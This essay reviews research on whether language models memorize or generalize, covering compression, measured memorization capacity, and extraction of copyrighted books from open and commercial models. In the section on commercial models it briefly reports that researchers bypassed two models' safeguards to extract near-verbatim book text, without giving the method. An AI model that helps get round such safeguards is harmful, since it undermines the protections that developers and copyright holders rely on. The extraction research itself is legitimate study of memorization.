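Defenders of language models often point out that people also recite, imitate and reuse patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that human cognition involves a great deal of statistical learning, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing. Yetman adds that rote memory is central to both human brains and digital computers.

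The reply is effective against the view that a single recited answer, or a training process based on patterns, rules out intelligence. It does not show that any particular answer from a model was more than recitation. A child who says that seven eights are fifty-six may or may not know how to multiply, and a teacher can find out by asking for a product that isn't in the times tables. It is fair to test a model in the same way.

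The same exam result can also be stronger evidence about a person than about a model. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 85,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training corpus. A bar exam candidate has probably not seen most of the questions before, but somebody has to check whether a model saw them in training.

Block considered the more extreme possibility that people process information exactly as his machine does. He was not sure what he would say then. If "intelligence" refers to whatever human processing is, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent, but he compared the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist and remain an atheist. Block treated the possibility as an empirical question and thought there was already evidence against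 it, since nobody had recorded his critics' remarks in advance and inserted them in their brains, and the experiments in any journal of cognitive psychology suggested that people work differently.

### What would tell them apart

The difference between a table and a system that calculates should be clearest as problems get longer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a finite rulebook able to answer every arithmetic question must contain an algorithm, because a table would need infinitely many entries. This argument doesn't apply to Block's machine, since only finitely many sums can be typed in an hour, but a finite test could still reveal the difference. A table with 100 million entries could hold the product of every pair of four-digit numbers but at most about one in 8,000 of the products of six-digit numbers, so its score would fall from 100% to almost zero.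 The score of a system that multiplies by the school method, and gets each single-digit product right 99% of the time, would fall much less. Four-digit problems need 16 such products and six-digit problems need 36, so its score would fall from about 85% to about 70%, ignoring mistakes in the adding.

Mistakes can be informative too. If Maria buys seven boxes of eggs instead of six, the answer is 79. A model that outputs 67 has given the answer to the old problem, which suggests retrieval. One that outputs 84 has multiplied correctly but not subtracted the broken eggs.

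A model that retrieves stored answers should also do better on questions that occur more often in its training text. This is a less reliable sign of retrieval, because common questions tend to be easy and practice can also improve a general procedure.

Many systems will be neither tables nor general procedures. Yetman cites work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early model that fills in masked words. BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it had picked up the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By that rule, "the judge thanked the actor" implies "the actor thanked the judge". The rule worked well on the usual test questions, including ones BERT had never seen, but failed on questions designed to break it. New questions therefore expose a shortcut only if it gives different answers from the proper method.

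Yetman doubts that any behaviour could settle the matter by itself. He imagines Maha driving home from work on a familiar route when her partner rings and asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. Or she may have tried one road after another, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in the neighbourhood. If a road were closed, the habit would fail, but she could still find the school by trying other roads. Failure would be just as ambiguous, since Maha could have a perfect map and still find every route blocked by roadworks.

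## Compression and the amount of text a model can store

Without a search tool, a language model can retrieve only what its parameters store. Information theory provides a way to measure this amount in bits, based on the fact that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it.

### Why prediction is compression

Imagine two people with identical copies of a language model, one of whom wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the sender can encode it in about −log2 *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their costs add up. The total is the code length of the passage:

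ℓ(x) = −log2 P(x)

Take the sentence "Seven eights are fifty-six" and treat each word as one token. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| eights | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| are | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| fifty-six | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| Whole sentence | 1/16,777,216 | 24 bits |

Without a model, encoding each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 16.6 bits, or 66 bits for four tokens.

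The sender can get close to 24 bits with a method called arithmetic coding. She divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "Seven" gets a piece 1/1,024 wide. She divides that piece among the possible second tokens, keeps the part that belongs to "eights", and continues in the same way. After four tokens, she has an interval 1/16,777,216 wide, and she sends a binary number that identifies it. The receiver makes the same divisions with his copy of the model and reads off each token from the piece the number falls in. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula by which the message would take 25 bits, one more than the ideal.

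Training reduces the model's prediction error, −log *p* for the token that actually comes next. This is also the ideal code length for that token, so training a model to predict text also trains a compressor.

If the model had learned what seven eights are, it might give "fifty-six" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/32, and the sentence would take 20 bits to encode. That is four bits shorter, whether the model stored this one line of the times table or learned to multiply, so a short code length is no evidence for one over the other. But code lengths can be used to set a limit on how much of a model's success could come from storage.

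### Counting the size of the compressor

Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech. One was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model DeepMind trained mainly on text. The figures below are percentages of the original size. The language models compressed the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, while gzip, an ordinary file compressor, was given the whole file.

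| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| 3.2-million-parameter model, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so stored passages may account for some of the 8.3%. They don't explain the results for photographs and speech well. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that websites had contained such files written out as text, yet Chinchilla compressed the photographs more than the PNG image format did (58.5%) and the speech more than the FLAC audio format did (30.3%). (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4% and 16.4%, slightly better than the figures in its table.) The model must have picked up regularities within each 2,048-byte piece as it processed it. That is good evidence against pure retrieval,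 though the regularities may have been simple, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be alike.

These percentages leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, so counting it turns one gigabyte of Wikipedia into 140. A fair comparison adds the two parts together:

L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D | M) is the code length of the data given the model. A lookup table holding the entire text would reduce L(D | M) to almost nothing but increase L(M) to the size of the text. Storing a passage therefore saves no bits overall unless it occurs more than once. Delétang and colleagues trained small models of various sizes on Wikipedia and found that every dataset had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more bits to L(M) than they removed from L(D | M).

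Prequential coding is another way to measure compressed size. The model predicts each passage before training on it, and the total is the sum of the resulting code lengths plus the size of the training script, excluding the parameters. A model can't have stored a passage it hasn't trained on, so retrieval helps only with duplicates and near-duplicates. Delétang and colleagues did not use this method because it requires training during both encoding and decoding, which takes a great deal of compute for large models.

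A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding the letter *b* to a file makes the compressed file only slightly longer, we can treat *b* as a likely continuation. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to generate text, images and sound, and the images were much noisier than Chinchilla's. They concede that good compression does not strongly guarantee good output. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes this method as heuristic and looks for a formal connection between compressors and predictors.

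### Whether better compressors are more capable

The idea of using compression to test intelligence is older than today's models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it through Matthew Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as a benchmark and the Hutter Prize, which has rewarded people for compressing Wikipedia since 2006. Methods based on language models now compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for gzip, according to *Know Your Limits* (2025).

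*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) had existing models compress external collections of text and compared the results with their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. According to *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), models that produced shorter codes tended to score higher, and the relation was almost linear. The 2026 paper objects that the measurement applies only to the bare model, whereas people now often use models inside systems that have tools and feedback and can do much more.

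Both sides of the memorization objection predict this correlation, so it doesn't help decide between them. Larger models store more and also tend to generalize better, so their codes would get shorter and their scores higher whether the answers came from storage or from generalization. Compression is a more informative measure when the text is new to the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) uses code length as a test of generalization, and the cleanest material for such a test is text written after the model's training cutoff. A model that still compresses this text well must have learned something that applies to new text, though it might be no more than grammar and stock phrases.

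### A guarantee from a short description

Learning theory makes part of this precise. Let R̂(h) be the share of training items that a model *h* gets wrong, and R(h) the share it would get wrong over the whole source that the items came from. Let *n* be the number of independent items and L(h) the number of bits needed to write down the model in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

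R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck. A table that uses even one bit for each training item has L(h) = *n*, which makes the square root at least 0.59, so the table could be right on every training item and still be wrong on more than half of new items.

An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 128 billion bits. If 15 trillion training tokens were independent items, the square root would be about 0.05, and the model's error rate on new tokens could be at most about five percentage points above its rate on the training text. But the tokens in a document depend on one another. If the independent items were documents of 1,000 tokens, *n* would fall to 15 billion and the square root would rise to 1.7, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing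 it down to 0.1 would require compressing the model from 16 GB to about 54 MB without spoiling its predictions. This is why researchers compress language models before deriving such bounds for them.

Even a tight bound covers only new items from the same source as the training data. New web pages repeat old ones and contain the same kinds of school problem, so a model that filled in templates could easily meet the bound. The bound also does not apply to a question that an examiner has deliberately altered, because that question is not a random draw from the web.

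### Separating a dataset from its source

To say how much a model has stored, one has to separate what it has learned about its particular training text from what it has learned about English, arithmetic and everything else behind the text. Morris and colleagues do this with a definition. Let X be the dataset, Θ the true source of the data and Θ̂ the trained model, and let H stand for the number of bits needed to describe something. The model's total information about the dataset is H(X) − H(X | Θ̂), the amount by which it shortens the description. The part they call unintended memorization is

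H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Memorization is the number of bits the model would still save for someone who already knew the source perfectly. The rest of the bits it saves count as generalization. Suppose a web page reads "Call Anna on", followed by a telephone number. Knowledge of English makes the first words easier to predict, so any good model saves bits on them. The digits are unpredictable even to someone with perfect English, so if the model saves 20 bits on the digits, it has memorized 20 bits about that page.

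Nobody knows the true source of ordinary text, so Morris and colleagues had to use a stronger model as a stand-in. To avoid this problem, they also trained on random strings, which contain nothing to generalize from. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) explains the method plainly. Each string has 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2^11, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. If the trained model can encode one of its training strings in 300 bits, its parameters must contain the other 404.

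Morris and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of random strings. The models stored nearly all of the smaller sets, but past a certain size, adding more strings no longer increased the total stored. They took this maximum as the model's capacity, and it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. Models with 16-bit parameters stored 3.51 bits per parameter and those with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83, so doubling the bits used for each parameter increased capacity by only 9%. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 20-million-parameter model can store 72 million bits, or about 100,000 of the random strings.

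Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement on a 2.2-million-parameter model, which they had first trained on Wikipedia, and got 3.95 bits per parameter after 256,000 training steps. After 16,000 steps, the same model had stored only 3.04 bits per parameter. Strings the model had never seen each showed less than a quarter of a bit of memorization, so the method does not count unseen text as stored.

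On real text, models memorized until the data filled their capacity, and then their unintended memorization fell as they began to generalize. Loss on held-out text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved again once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left to store passages separately can reduce its loss only by using what the passages have in common. The 2025 abstract called the shift to generalization "grokking", a term for a delayed switch from memorizing to a general method. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, describes the shift without using that term.

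The explanation is plausible, and it goes against the assumption that more training data must mean more memorization. But it describes an average over the dataset, so a model can generalize from most of its training text and still have memorized the answers to a popular exam word for word.

Capacity also limits how well an outsider can tell whether a passage was in a model's training data. This task, called membership inference, usually involves checking whether the model gives the passage a suspiciously short code. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a law for how well this works. The task gets harder as the dataset grows relative to capacity, and for large models with modern training sets the law predicts results close to guessing on an average passage. Failing to detect a question this way is therefore weak evidence that it was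 absent from the training data.

### Facts per parameter

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reached a lower figure, about 2 bits per parameter, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*. They used invented facts, each consisting of a thing, an attribute and a value, whereas Morris and colleagues used random tokens. The two figures need not conflict, because a fact is useful only if the model can produce it when asked, and a model that learns facts from sentences must also use parameters for the sentences. Experiments with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model, gave more varied results. Tan and colleagues measured between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per adapter parameter on their small model. On two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they measured 2.0 to 2.5, and the figures were still rising when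 they stopped. On three smaller models from the Pythia family, they measured only 0.7 to 1.3. The number of bits per parameter also depended on where the parameters were. With about 37,000 parameters, an adapter in one type of layer stored 1.5 times as much as an adapter in another.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall. Li argues that nobody can derive the founding year of a minor university from general principles. A guesser might narrow it down to about 500 possible years, but identifying the right one takes about 9 bits of information, which the model must have stored. A model that recalls many such facts must therefore have enough parameters to hold them.

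In practice Li measures accuracy on questions rather than counting bits. He put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. He then used this relation to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores, with a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more refusals. He also sorted the questions by whether six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right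 and a larger one got wrong. This builds some of the relation between accuracy and size into the test, although most of the 93 models were not used in the sorting.

Li's most useful result for the memorization objection is that, among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. The change was 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li cites another group's estimate that, over much the same period, models' ability per parameter, as measured by standard benchmarks, doubled about every three and a half months. If models had made those gains by storing more of the world's facts, their recall of obscure facts should have improved too. A sceptic can still say that newer models store more of the benchmarks themselves, which Li's questions would not detect because benchmarks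 take up very little storage.

### How many books would fit

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. That is 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. *LLMZip* (2023) used LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, to compress a sample of English text to 0.709 bits per character. At roughly four characters per token, a token takes 2.8 bits. Even compressed, the training text is therefore about 1,500 times too large for the model to store, unless repetition across documents makes it much more compressible than the sample.

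At 0.709 bits per character, a book of 700,000 characters takes about half a million bits, so the same capacity of 28.8 billion bits would hold about 57,600 such books.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Capacity | Bits per token, for 15 trillion tokens | Books of half a million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2 | 2 GB | 0.001 | 32,000 |
| 8 billion | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 0.002 | 57,600 |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 250 GB | 0.13 | 4 million |
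| 1 trillion | 3.6 | 450 GB | 0.24 | 7.2 million |

Several assumptions make these figures generous. Morris and colleagues got the 3.6 bits from models with at most 20 million parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times larger than the largest of these. Their models were also trained on the same strings for a million steps, while a model with trillions of training tokens is trained on much of its text only a few times. A book can be stored in as little as half a million bits only if the model already predicts English well, and that knowledge takes up space in the same parameters, along with everything else the model has learned about facts, programming languages and arithmetic. The number of bits assumed per character is optimistic too. At the 0.85 bits per byte in *Know Your Limits*, the model could store about 48,000 books instead of 57,600.

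The argument from capacity is weaker for the largest models. A trillion parameters could hold about 8% of 15 trillion tokens at 2.8 bits per token. If GPT-5.5 had 4.7 trillion parameters and its training text were no longer than Llama 3's, it could hold about 40%. Its training text is probably longer, and a model that used all its capacity to store text would have none left for anything else. Still, this kind of calculation can't settle the question for the largest models as the ratio of 1,500 to 1 does for the small one. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for any one token, but Li found that their factual recall follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number in use, so this doesn't make the argument stronger.

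### Why the average falls and some passages stay

If a model can store at most C bits about its training text, and the text consists of *n* independent passages, the average stored per passage is at most C/*n*. Doubling the number of passages halves this ceiling. The adapter experiments of Tan and colleagues show the division at work. They trained an adapter with 197,000 parameters on random strings of 704 bits each, in three separate runs:

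| Strings in the training set | Bits stored in total | Average per string |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 620,000 | 303 |
| 4,096 | 620,000 | 151 |
| 8,192 | 653,000 | 80 |

Because companies have trained models on more and more text, a model of a given size is now less likely to store any particular ordinary passage.

Models store more of some passages than others, and repetition makes a large difference. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues added questions about made-up users to an adapter's training data. The answer to each was a random eight-digit number, which carries 26.4 bits. When the question and answer appeared once in the training set, which the adapter went through three times, it stored 4.5 of those bits. It stored 18.9 with four copies and 23.8 with sixteen. A passage that hundreds of websites reproduce can therefore take up many times the average share of a model's capacity,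 which helps explain how researchers have recovered whole books from models.

Test questions are also very short. A question with its answer might run to 400 characters, or about 280 bits at the rate in *LLMZip*. A benchmark of 10,000 such questions would need 2.8 million bits, which is 0.01 per cent of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model could store hundreds of benchmarks and hardly do any worse on other tasks. Limited capacity is therefore a strong argument against the claim that a model retrieves everything it writes, but it is almost no reason to doubt that the model retrieved the answers to a given test.

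A model with room to store the answers may not have stored them. Tan and colleagues also tested this by training adapters on 2,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, starting from a model that already got 77% of new sums right. Ordinary training on the correct answers raised this to around 95%. They then compared how well the adapter compressed its training answers with how well it compressed answers to other sums, correcting for chance differences between the two sets. The adapter held about 193 bits specific to its training examples, less than a tenth of a bit per sum. An answer takes about ten bits to write down, so stored answers can't account for the improvement. The underlying model may have memorized many sums in its earlier training, which this method would not detect.

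They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The adapter reached similar accuracy with about 57 bits specific to the training examples. It stored none of the planted secrets, because the model almost never guessed one and so almost never received a reward for doing so. Reinforcement learning may therefore raise a model's scores with less memorization than ordinary training would cause, at least when the model can find the answer by itself. The experiment used one small model and two artificial tasks, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

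### Blurry pictures and laws of motion

In 2023 Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, and he was right that the model fills in lost detail with guesses. Delétang and colleagues could recover a text exactly only because they kept the code that corrects the model's predictions, whose length is the second term in L(M) + L(D | M). A chatbot's user gets the model without that code, so nothing corrects the model's wrong guesses.

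But a JPEG loses detail fairly evenly across the picture, whereas a language model may keep a software licence word for word and nothing of the blog post that linked to it. The comparison also suggests that compression only produces a worse copy, a problem Chiang himself recognised. The best way to compress a long list of sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. For a million sums of two three-digit numbers, the answers alone would take up more than a megabyte, but a program of a few hundred bytes would produce them all exactly.

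Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes much further and argues that a model that predicts text well enough must have worked out the reality that produced it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) recounts his example of a detective story, where a model can predict the culprit's name only by following the facts, the lies and the motives.

Queloz and Beckmann, both philosophers, reply that one can compress the same data by finding different patterns in it. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws, and could then predict where Venus would be. A stenographer could also have made the records much shorter by inventing abbreviations for recurring terms, but would have learned nothing about Venus. A program that makes zip files works like the stenographer, by finding repeated strings and common symbols. Queloz and Beckmann hold that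 understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes compression possible, but compression does not prove that the compressor has one. Understanding depends on which structure the compressor has found and how deep it goes. They point out that even within language, a table of which words tend to follow which falls far short of a grasp of English grammar.

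This seems a better answer to Chiang than Sutskever's, because it allows for models that have learned the rules of addition but only the surface of contract law. It also explains why we can learn so little from a good overall compression rate. Suppose a detective novel takes half a million bits to encode and has eight equally likely suspects. A model that has followed none of the clues needs three bits to encode the culprit's name, and a model that has solved the case needs almost none. The difference is about 0.0006% of the book's code length, and predicting commas slightly better could shorten the code by far more. To find out whether a model solved the case, an examiner has to look at those three bits separately, in a novel the model has not read.

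## Training text recovered from models

A model's capacity limits how much of its training text it can store but does not determine which parts. Extraction tests can identify some of the stored text.

### The fifty-token test

In the usual test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and prompt the model with the first 50. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, match the original exactly. In the simplest form of the test, the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each passage has one yes-or-no result.

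Because chatbots usually pick tokens at random, the same prompt may produce the passage on one attempt but not the next. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated *p*, the probability of the exact continuation, by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens.

An early Llama model with 30 billion parameters had a 35% chance (*p*) of producing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* word for word, so it would take about three attempts to get it. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 80% would have a *p* of only about 0.001% (0.8^50). The model has to average about 87% per token to reach 0.1%.

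A continuation that a model generates with a probability *p* of 0.1% has a code length of about 10 bits. *LLMZip* suggests a figure of 2.8 bits per token for ordinary English. At that rate, 50 tokens would take 140 bits, and a model would generate them by chance about once in 10^42 attempts.

Some passages are far more predictable than average, so Cooper and colleagues also ran negative controls, which test a model on text it cannot have memorized. They used four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of the novels, the most likely of some 62,000 passages had a probability of about 1 in 10^16, even with long prompts.

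They also tested Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and it reproduced text from only four places in the book, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Both appear widely on the web. A successful extraction therefore shows that a model has stored the words, but the model may have learned them from a source other than the book being tested.

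### Matches of five words

Shorter matches are weaker evidence. At the same 2.8 bits per token, five words take about 19 bits. A model would therefore produce a given five-word sequence by chance about once in 500,000 attempts, and a stock phrase much more often.

The minimum length of a match is at issue in a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper about models given extra training on novels. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), the researchers had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt of a book, then asked the model under test 100 times to expand the summary into prose. They marked every run of five or more words that an output shared with any part of the book. After pooling all the outputs, they reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

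Cooper argues that five words are too few, and that pooling makes the problem worse. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs of several hundred words each. That gives roughly ten million places where a match could begin, so odds of one in 500,000 no longer rule out luck.

The model may also get some of the wording from the summaries. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book has the same eight words, they count as memorized. The researchers discarded runs of five words that the output shared with the summary, but here the summary has the words in a different order, so they would not be discarded.

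A negative control could show how much these problems matter. Any coverage of books published after the models were trained would be a false positive, but Cooper reports that the researchers did not run the whole procedure on such books. In one comparison, they gave GPT-4o its extra training on synthetic stories instead of real novels, and it still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. GPT-4o may well have memorized parts of the novel earlier, so this figure isn't a clean measure of false positives. But in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

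Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as genuine extraction, and thinks it plausible that extra training can reveal much memorized text. Cooper objects to the coverage figure, and the objection seems right. As Cooper allows, many short matches could together be good evidence, but only if someone first measures how many occur in books the model has never seen.

### Whole books from open models

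Cooper and colleagues applied the longer test to 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and other developers had used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random. The rest included famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and measured coverage, which is the share of the book's text that fell inside at least one extracted continuation. The table gives coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

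| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

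At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 4% and 6%. For most of the 200 books, its coverage was below 2%.

Every prompt in this test contains 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't mean that a model can recite a book. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first six tokens of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output. Their program tracked several likely continuations and followed the most probable one. It also inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter.

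The model produced the entire 300-page book almost word for word, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and italics. This is retrieval, because a general knowledge of English and boarding-school stories would not be enough to produce the same 77,000 words. Cooper and colleagues call it an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

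### Commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied four commercial models using only the text they produced, because companies usually don't let outsiders see their models' token probabilities. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave the models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

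With their safeguards in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the same *Harry Potter* book. Gemini's longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words. After Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of the other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%.

Other books yielded much less. Across eleven books still in copyright, most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. An average book would probably yield even less, because Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. As a negative control, they tried a novel from July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models could continue even its opening. All four models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance.

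Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so these percentages do not show how the models rank by amount memorized. GPT-4.1 scored low on *Harry Potter* partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter.

GPT-4.1 also continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters in the right scene. In its version, Ser Waymar faces pale attackers in the snow with his sword raised, much as in the novel, but no passage was close enough to the original to count as recovered text. A test for exact wording misses this kind of knowledge of characters and plot.

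### Planting text in the training data

Recovering a book from a finished model does not reveal how many copies of it were in the training data. Researchers can control that number by planting text in the data themselves.

For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. One version of each model was trained on only the web text, and the other was also trained on planted book passages, biographies, test questions and other items. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. This separates the effect of repetition on memorization from the effect of simplicity, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary web text because repeated text is often simple too.

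For book passages, they mainly measured the probability the model assigned to the text, which can reveal memorization too weak for the model to recite anything. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the larger corpus, predicted a planted passage better than one left out of the data. Guessing would give 50%. The passages came from little-read books.

| Copies in the training data | Planted passage more predictable |
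|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% |
| 4 | 55.6% |
| 16 | 73.2% |
| 64 | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% |

The models showed hardly any sign of memorization after a single copy, but unmistakable signs after 64. Personal details took fewer copies to memorize in the smaller corpus. With 16 copies of a biography in that corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply missing details if the prompt contained enough of the rest. The models began to memorize questions from some of the planted tests after a single copy.

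On nearly every task, memorization rose more slowly with repetition in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Memorization also depended on when the copies appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues planted the text only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized it. Planting it only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading it throughout.

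Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested exact recall. They continued training partly trained Pythia models in two versions, one of which also included new passages from the internet. After training once on a passage, in a batch with 127 other examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at best an average of 12 consecutive tokens. When they shuffled the passage's tokens into nonsense, it reproduced about five. Recall was worse with larger batches, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues conclude that exact recall requires a fair amount of repetition.

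Better models needed fewer exposures to memorize a passage. A 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced longer stretches after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Models also memorized more when Huang and colleagues inserted the passages later in training, when the models had become better at predicting ordinary text.

### Passages seen once

Models sometimes reproduce a passage that seems to occur only once in their training data. Huang and colleagues examined rare passages that Pythia had apparently memorized and found other explanations. In 54% of cases the model was filling in a template, and in 21% the corpus contained variants that an exact search had missed. Another 17% continued a pattern, such as a numbered list, and the remaining 8% combined common phrases in a way the prompt made clear.

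Stanford AI Lab reports that Pythia completed a list of medical abbreviations, including "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase", exactly as it appeared in a document that occurred once in the corpus. But a version of the model saved before training reached that document produced the same words. A long exact match is therefore good evidence that a model stored a page of a novel, but not that it stored a list of abbreviations.

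In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) argue that a passage seen only once in training can leave a trace in a model. They tracked passages that appeared only once in the training data of two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. To exclude simple text, they kept only passages that a file compressor could not shrink by more than a fifth. They gave the model 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the original text.

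The models had memorized only a small fraction of these passages, and their recall of that fraction did not steadily fade as training went on. Some passages seemed lost at one point and came back later, although the model had not been trained on them again. Small random changes to the parameters could also bring such passages back.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Huang and colleagues tested single exposures with only 16 passages, so they could easily have missed something that happens to one passage in a thousand. They also required an exact match, while Duan and colleagues allowed for small errors.

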